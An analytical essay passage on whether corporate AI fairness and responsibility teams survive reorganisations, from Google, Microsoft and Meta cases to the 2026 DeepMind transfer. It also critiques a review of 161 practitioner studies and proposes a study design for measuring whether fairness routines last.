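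In early 2024, Gennai left and Google moved 90% of the team into Trust and Safety, part of its global affairs division. According to Digital Watch, Google said the work would continue but gave few details. The team had spent little more than a year in the compliance office.

In April, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced that the responsible AI teams in its research division, where Croak's organisation had been based, would move to Google DeepMind, the company's main AI lab. In his memo, *Building for our AI future*, he wrote that this would put them closer to where Google built its models, and that the reorganisation as a whole would make responsibility clearer. Fox Business noted in *Google consolidates AI-focused DeepMind, Research teams* that Google had recently paused Gemini's image generator because it produced historically inaccurate pictures. The memo does not connect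 the pause to the move.

### The 2026 move out of DeepMind

Two years later, Google decided to move a responsibility team in the opposite direction. In late August 2026, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that about 90 people would move from DeepMind to global affairs in early September. Global affairs handles lobbying, public policy, and Trust and Safety.

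The team assesses whether Google's models could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and studies how chatbots affect users psychologically, according to *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. This description of the team does not mention fairness between groups, so the case is more useful as evidence about transfers than about fairness work.

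Google said bringing its safety and responsibility teams together would give them more influence over its models and products. Helen King, the DeepMind vice-president in charge of the team, said it would keep its remit, headcount, computing resources and access to DeepMind. Some employees still worried that it would lose independence and find it harder to spot risks in new models.

Both views are plausible. Someone outside the lab can criticise a model without worrying about a boss who wants to release it. But global affairs has to defend Google's products to governments, so its managers may not welcome bad results either. The team may also find out about new models later if it no longer works alongside the people who build them.

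The transfer may have had little to do with the team itself. Earlier in August, three DeepMind engineers described a wider shift of power from the lab to Google's headquarters (Fortune, *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling*, 2026).

OpenAI also restructured that month and reportedly disbanded its preparedness team (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). That team dealt with catastrophic risks, not fairness.

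### Did units that write binding rules last longer?

| Team | Size | Authority | What the company cut or moved | What remained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google Ethical AI, 2020–21 | Not reported | Advice and research | Both leaders left, and the group moved under a new executive | A larger responsible AI organisation |
| Meta Responsible Innovation, 2022 | About 24 | Probably advice only | The whole team; most members moved to other jobs | A separate Responsible AI unit |
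| Twitter machine-learning ethics, 2022 | Not reported | Research and tools | The whole team | Published research |
| Microsoft Ethics and Society, 2022–23 | About 30, then 7 | Mainly advice | The whole team, in two steps | The Office of Responsible AI |
| Google Responsible Innovation, 2024 | Not reported | Reviews, optional for most products | The founder left, and 90% of the team moved | Reviews, in a new division |
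| DeepMind responsibility team, 2026 | About 90 | Risk assessment | The whole team, to global affairs | The same remit and headcount, according to Google |

In the clearest comparison, Microsoft closed the team that mainly advised and kept the office that wrote the rules. The office's review process was still running in 2026. A plausible reason for the difference is that a company can close an advisory team without changing other departments' procedures, but if those procedures require departments to report to an office, it has to rewrite them before closing that office.

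Two teams at one company are weak evidence, though, and they differed in other ways. Ethics and Society was part of the AI organisation, whose leaders were under pressure to release products quickly, so its position may have mattered more than its lack of authority. The teams' work was also less clearly divided than the table suggests. The former employee said that Ethics and Society also created rules in areas where Microsoft had none.

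Google's history complicates the pattern further. The Ethical AI group had no power to require anything, yet Google kept it and added staff around it, perhaps because the public was watching. The Responsible Innovation team ran formal reviews from inside a compliance office, but Google broke it up. The reviews may have been more secure than the team, since Google's 2023 update describes building them into the company's general system for managing risk, which does not depend on any one team.

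A rule-writing unit therefore seems somewhat safer than an advisory one, but I would not put much weight on that from these cases alone.

### Did the transfers preserve the work?

When a company reorganises, keeping its fairness specialists employed is easier than keeping their work going. The voice company in the earlier example has 40 products and three fairness specialists, who can test 27 of them in a year. Suppose it moves each specialist into a different product team, where they test that team's product and their new manager fills the rest of their time with other tasks. The company can truthfully say that it kept all three specialists and moved them closer to its products. But they now test three products instead of 27, and nobody compares the results.

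Meta and Microsoft both described their changes this way. The arrangement can work, but outsiders can't judge whether it did without knowing how many of the reassigned people still had fairness in their job descriptions a year later and which tests they still ran. Neither company's statements include this information. At Microsoft, the seven people who remained said they were too few to carry out their plans.

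The Waymo study is a rare case in which public records show what happened to a piece of fairness work after someone left. Gebru had proposed the study, and her departure interrupted it, but Google's researchers later resumed it, according to the company. Waymo would review the results and decide whether the researchers could publish them, so the public might never learn what the study found.

King's assurances about the DeepMind team are unusually specific, so Google could show whether it has kept them. Each year it could publish the team's headcount, how many models the team assessed before release and how long the team had to assess each one. Google's public policy website has a 2026 progress report and a four-phase process for responsible development, but the team that carries out the process could shrink without the published process changing.

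### Effects on products

Companies have occasionally linked these teams to changes in a product. Croak said in 2021 that her team had helped with software that detects abnormal heart rhythms from a fingertip placed on a phone. In tests, the software made more errors for people with darker skin, and Google had to deal with this before release. In 2022, Google decided not to release its image generator Imagen, partly because early checks suggested it favoured lighter skin and stereotyped some professions by gender. Both accounts come from Google and give no error rates, but they suggest that the work could affect what the company released.

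Microsoft and employees disagree about what the company's Ethics and Society team achieved. In 2022, the team warned in a memo that Bing Image Creator could imitate living artists and harm their livelihoods. It proposed blocking artists' names from prompts and creating a marketplace for their work. Employees say that Microsoft did neither before it launched the tool in several countries. Microsoft says it changed the tool before launch to address the team's concerns.

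None of these accounts compares how a company's products treated different groups before and after it closed or moved a team. Even a company that made the comparison might find no change at first. If the voice company closed its fairness team just after cutting group B's error rate to 5%, the rate could stay there as long as the model and its users stayed the same. A new version might raise it to 20% a year and a half later. By then, few people would connect the rise with the closure, and the company might not notice the rise at all, because the people who ran the accent test would be gone.

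## Whether practice has become more established since 2019

Closures and transfers at a few large companies cannot show what has happened across the industry. The broadest evidence is Deng and colleagues' August 2026 review of 161 studies. They conclude that responsible AI work has become more professional since 2019, but that companies still tend to give it lower priority than other AI development. Hardly any of the studies followed the same people or teams over time, so the review is much better evidence that formal practice has spread than that it lasts.

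### How Deng and colleagues found and coded the studies

Deng and colleagues looked for peer-reviewed research from 2018 to August 2025 on how people in industry do responsible AI work. They included only studies that gathered evidence from practitioners, for example through interviews or surveys. They left out papers that only presented a tool and studies that covered only public bodies, such as Veale and colleagues' interviews with tax offices and police forces.

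They started with 45 papers they already knew, then searched four computer science databases for words such as "fairness", "interview" and "industry". Some databases in other fields returned too many results to read, so they checked the first 300 for each query and then searched the relevant journals one by one. Finally, they checked the references in the papers they had found, and later papers that cited them, until they found nothing new.

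Two of the nine authors took structured notes on the papers' methods, findings and recommendations, and grouped them into themes. The other authors read five papers each and suggested changes to the themes, and the first two then went through the remaining papers. None of them used generative AI to read or analyse the papers. The procedure is good at showing which subjects recur but weaker as a measure of change, because they did not rate each study's quality or test whether two readers would code a paper the same way.

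The papers include 106 interview studies, which had an average of 27 participants. Twenty-eight papers used surveys and 26 used workshops, and some combined methods. Only three used contextual inquiry, which involves observing and questioning people at their work, and two ran controlled experiments.

A few of the review's figures are unreliable. It gives the share of papers with American participants as about 80% in one place and 38% in another. It also reports a standard deviation of 25.79 for interview samples of 12 to 55 people, although the standard deviation for that range cannot exceed about 21.5. These errors do not undermine the review's themes, but they are a reason to treat its counts as approximate.

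### More formal practice, but still a low priority

Deng and colleagues found that studies published since 2023 differ markedly from earlier ones, but that some problems persist.

| | Studies up to 2022 | Studies since 2023 | Problems that persist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff | Individual advocates | Posts such as responsible AI engineer, designer or policy analyst | Far fewer staff than model development has |
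| Fairness testing | Often none, or improvised after a public incident | In-house procedures, which sometimes begin when a team first defines the problem | Too little time for a thorough test |
| Internal policies | Principles with little effect on technical teams | Compulsory checklists, internal audits and steering committees | Policies that are hard to turn into engineering tasks |
| Users | Little involvement | Users help to test products and report failures | Users are mostly consulted after the main features are settled |

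Some of the evidence for this change is weaker than the review's wording suggests. Deng and colleagues cite seven papers to show that many practitioners now have established procedures for fairness testing. Two researchers led four of the seven between them, and another paper is about red teaming, in which people attack a language model to find its weaknesses. The review also treats the 2024 follow-up to the fairness checklist study as a sign that practitioners now use such checklists in their work, although most participants in that study were describing what they expected to do.

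The evidence of low priority comes from more papers. Deng and colleagues report that more than 120 of the 161 papers mention companies giving responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. Their yearly totals imply that 54 of the papers appeared before 2023 and 107 since. Even if all 54 early papers mentioned this, at least 67 later ones did too, so the reports do not come only from the early years.

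The count cannot show whether the complaint has become more or less common. If the total were 121, for example, the share of papers that mention it could have fallen from 100% before 2023 to 63% since, or risen from 26% to 100%. The count may also be a rough estimate, because Deng and colleagues give the same figure, "more than 120", for papers in which practitioners lack expertise.

A company can create a fairness role without giving the person in it enough time, money or authority, so formal roles can exist even where fairness work has low priority. The review cites the same study, *Pragmatic Fairness* (Smith and colleagues, 2025), as evidence of both formal roles and low priority. Many of the fairness specialists in that study had built their own testing procedures, but participants said that unreasonable time limits held back their work.

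The same thing could happen at the voice company. Suppose nobody tested accents in 2019, but by 2024 the company has a fairness lead and a written procedure for testing them. The test takes six days, and the product manager allows two before each release. A researcher who asks about roles and procedures will hear about progress, while one who asks about schedules will hear that fairness comes last, and both accounts will be accurate.

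Specialists may also get support only for the part of their work that suits the company. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics in industry. They call what these people achieved a "minimum viable ethics", which has little room for ethical questions outside legal compliance and product quality. A fairness lead in this position could get an accent test approved as quality control, but might struggle to get the company to consider whether it should replace human operators at all.

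Another explanation is that companies have mostly adopted the remedies that are easiest to add. *Responsible AI Practices*, a separate 2025 review, found that the barriers to this work occur across whole organisations, and that technical remedies address only some of them. A company can quickly install a fairness toolkit without changing how it sets launch dates or decides promotions.

### The few comparisons over time

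Most of the change that Deng and colleagues describe comes from comparing studies of different people. Interviewing the same people again is a stronger method. According to their review, Vaast (2025) interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023 for *Experiencing and Addressing the Moral Ambivalence of Developing Digital Technology*, and the practitioners felt that AI ethics had come to matter more.

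Vaast's own summary instead reports 55 interviews in 2020 and 43 in 2023. The figures would be consistent if 26 people took part in both rounds. Assuming one interview each per round, 29 of the original 55 would then have dropped out and 17 people would have been new in 2023. If developers who had lost their jobs or their interest in ethics were less likely to return, the second round would give too hopeful a picture.

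The study is also limited as evidence of changes in practice because Vaast asked how AI developers deal with moral ambivalence, which arises when there are reasonable arguments for opposite courses of action. Developers may well think about this more than they used to, but that would not show that their employers test for fairness more often.

Losing participants is a common problem in this kind of research. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people understand AI, draws on interviews with 30 practitioners in 2021 and 27 in 2023. Researchers invited the same professionals to both rounds, but only 13 took part in both.

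In the other comparison cited in the review, Oldfield (2023, *Technical challenges and perception*) asked a new group the questions that Holstein and colleagues had asked 267 practitioners. In the new group, 45% said they prioritised fairness, compared with 21% in the earlier survey, and 10% did not prioritise it at all, compared with 36%.

Oldfield advertised the survey to more than 2,000 people but only 21 responded, so the rapid progress these figures suggest may not be real. Judging by the percentages, 20 of them answered this question and nine said they prioritised fairness. Even if the 20 were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 68%. If five of the nine had ignored the invitation, the result would have been 27%.

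Half of Oldfield's respondents worked at companies with fewer than 250 employees, while the earlier survey reached many more people at very large companies. Some practitioners declined to take part because their employer might not like it. Oldfield ran no statistical tests and submitted the paper in September 2022, so it cannot confirm a change that Deng and colleagues date to 2023.

Other answers in the survey were less encouraging. About 30% of respondents had metrics or KPIs for monitoring fairness, the same as before. More respondents than before had control over how their data was collected, but fewer considered fairness when collecting it.

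Deng and colleagues quote Oldfield on "a general move within the practitioner community to prioritize fairness". But Oldfield wrote only that the results "could indicate" such a move, and added that the main motives were avoiding lawsuits and bad publicity. In respondents' own answers, however, product quality came first, at 95%, ahead of the law at 68%. Oldfield's overall view was much gloomier than the quotation suggests. Oldfield's later article, *The gap between AI practitioners and ethics is widening* (2023), describes practitioners as overwhelmed by guidance from too many sources.

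### What surveys of companies count

Larger surveys avoid tiny samples, but they mostly count the measures companies say they have. *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,000 organisations in 20 industries and 19 regions to assess how far each had put organisational and operational measures for responsible AI into practice. A single survey cannot show a trend, but this one could serve as a baseline for later ones.

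The AI Company Data Initiative, a partnership between the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, analysed public disclosures from 2,972 companies for *Responsible AI in practice* and found that 13% aligned their AI strategy with a formal framework. The initiative also reports that only 14% of boards regularly discuss AI, although the share of companies using AI in at least one business function rose from 78% to 88% in a year. Disclosures can understate or overstate practice, since a company may have a fairness process it never mentions or publish a framework its engineers never read.

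Consultancies have surveyed companies about their own progress. McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey* gives an average score of 2.0 on a scale from 0 to 4, which means the typical organisation was still introducing basics such as data quality guidelines and incident response plans. Such scores may be too high, since BCG's 2021 *Many Large Organizations Are Overestimating Their Responsible AI Maturity* reported that 55% of the organisations it surveyed had overrated themselves. Both firms sell advice to companies, so they have an interest in finding room for improvement.

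*LAAF* (2026), a paper on accountability for language models, describes a further weakness in counting review bodies. A survey would count a committee that meets, even if there is no record that it has ever changed a decision to deploy a system.

None of these surveys appears to track the number of fairness posts, or the size of fairness budgets, from year to year.

### Why more formal practice need not last longer

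Formal programmes can become much more common without lasting any longer. In the invented industry below, half of all fairness programmes close each year, and that rate stays the same.

| Year | Programmes left from earlier years | New programmes | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| 3 | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| 4 | 35 | 80 | 115 |

The total grows almost sixfold because more companies start programmes each year, but a programme that exists in year 4 is as likely to close within a year as one in year 1. Interviewers in year 4 would find formal roles in many more places than in year 1, and could easily conclude, wrongly, that the work had become secure.

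Changes in how researchers recruit interviewees could create an apparent trend where nothing has changed. Suppose 20 of 100 companies have a formal fairness process in both 2019 and 2024. In 2019, researchers interview an engineer at each of 20 randomly chosen companies and find four with a process. In 2024, they interview 20 people with "responsible AI" in their job titles, 16 of whom work at companies with a process. The share of interviewees at companies with a process rises from 20% to 80% only because the researchers recruited differently.

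Studies of specialists and studies of ordinary practitioners give different impressions. Boufaied and colleagues, whose interview study was published after the review's cut-off date, spoke to software practitioners in a range of roles and found that fairness practices were inconsistent and that deadlines often took priority over them. Researchers who look for people in current fairness posts will also miss those whose posts no longer exist, such as the engineers on Twitter's closed ethics team.

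Growth in responsible AI may not mean growth in fairness work. Deng and colleagues found four studies that compared how practitioners ranked different concerns, and privacy came first in all four. Fairness ranked fairly high in the studies from 2022 and 2023, but lower in those from 2024 and 2025. The samples differed too much to show a decline, but the studies give no evidence that fairness has become a higher priority relative to other concerns.

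The evidence is also mostly Western. Only nine of the 161 papers included participants from Asia, where several studies found that employers put innovation ahead of ethics. Fewer than half of the papers reported participants' gender and race, and many of those noted that white men were overrepresented.

The review's nine authors have all written papers that met its criteria, and five of them work at Microsoft Research. At least one of them co-wrote three of the nine early studies it cites for ad hoc advocacy. Their experience probably helped them find and understand the research, and they have compiled a database of the papers that others can use to check their work. Still, an independent team might have read some borderline papers differently.

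Generative AI may be the largest gap in the research. Most of the studies concern older systems that predict or classify, and Deng and colleagues call for research inside leading AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. A fairness routine can lapse when the technology changes, even if its supporters stay. If the voice company replaced its system with a language model that holds open-ended conversations, the old test of whether the system understood a request would miss rude or misleading replies. Somebody would have to design a new test, and recent studies have found that practitioners struggle to define a fair output.

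Deng and colleagues write that responsible AI work lasts longer when companies build it into existing processes, such as product reviews and launch gates. This is plausible and fits what practitioners say, but the studies rarely measured how long the work lasted. Deng and colleagues call for research that follows organisations for longer.

### How a study could measure survival

Researchers could measure whether fairness work lasts by following routines instead of people. A routine is something specific that staff either do or stop doing, such as testing a voice system on each accent group before every release. If the person who runs the test leaves, the researchers would ask the successor or the product manager whether it still happens. The study would therefore measure whether routines survive staff turnover, which damages studies that follow individuals.

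At each company, the researchers would list the fairness routines for every AI product, including any the responsible AI team does not know about. They would record whether a written process requires each routine, whether it is part of somebody's paid job, who can delay a release over it, and whether a customer or law requires it. *Towards a Responsible AI Organizational Maturity Model* (2025), which draws on interviews and design sessions with 90 experts, sets out 24 dimensions that could help researchers spot influences they had missed. The researchers should check documents as well as ask companies to rate themselves, because those ratings may be too high.

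Every six months for three years, the researchers would ask for records that answer three questions:

- Did staff run the test on the latest version of the product?
- Did the test include enough people from each group?
- Did anyone use the result in a decision?

Keeping the answers separate would let the researchers distinguish a routine that has stopped from one that has become a formality. They would also record departures, reorganisations, budget cuts and rushed launches, because lasting three years without such disruptions does not show that a routine is durable.

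Companies will retire some products during the study, which ends their routines for other reasons. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to study patients' survival, deals with this by counting only the cases still under observation at the start of each period:

share surviving two years = (1 − stopped in year 1 ÷ observed in year 1) × (1 − stopped in year 2 ÷ observed in year 2)

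Suppose the study begins with 100 routines that depend on an advocate. In the first year 20 stop, and at year's end companies retire the products behind another 10. Of the remaining 70, 14 stop in the second year. The estimated two-year survival rate is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. Counting the retired products as failures would understate it at 56%.

Companies that withdraw from the study are a harder problem, since a company may leave because it has just closed its fairness team. The researchers could ask every company to agree at the start to a final check if it withdraws.

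The study would have to be large. Suppose 60% of routines that depend on an advocate survive, compared with 80% of those that a written process requires. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, researchers would need about 80 routines of each kind if the routines' outcomes were independent. But a single reorganisation can end every routine at a company. If each company contributed ten routines, nearly all of the same kind, and the correlation between their outcomes were 0.3, the study would need 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as many routines, or nearly 600 at about 60 companies.

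Even a clear difference would not prove that the written process caused it, since companies that require fairness tests may also care more about fairness. A company that planned to introduce such a process could randomly choose which product teams got it two years before the others. Researchers could then compare how many routines survived in each group.

Access to companies would be the main obstacle, as Deng and colleagues acknowledge, though they note that researchers have managed long-term work inside companies in a few cases. Outsiders could run a smaller study without anyone's permission by collecting model cards from 2023 that include results by group, then checking whether the cards for later versions still do. A missing figure would not prove that the work had ended, since a company might keep testing but stop publishing, but researchers would know which companies to ask.
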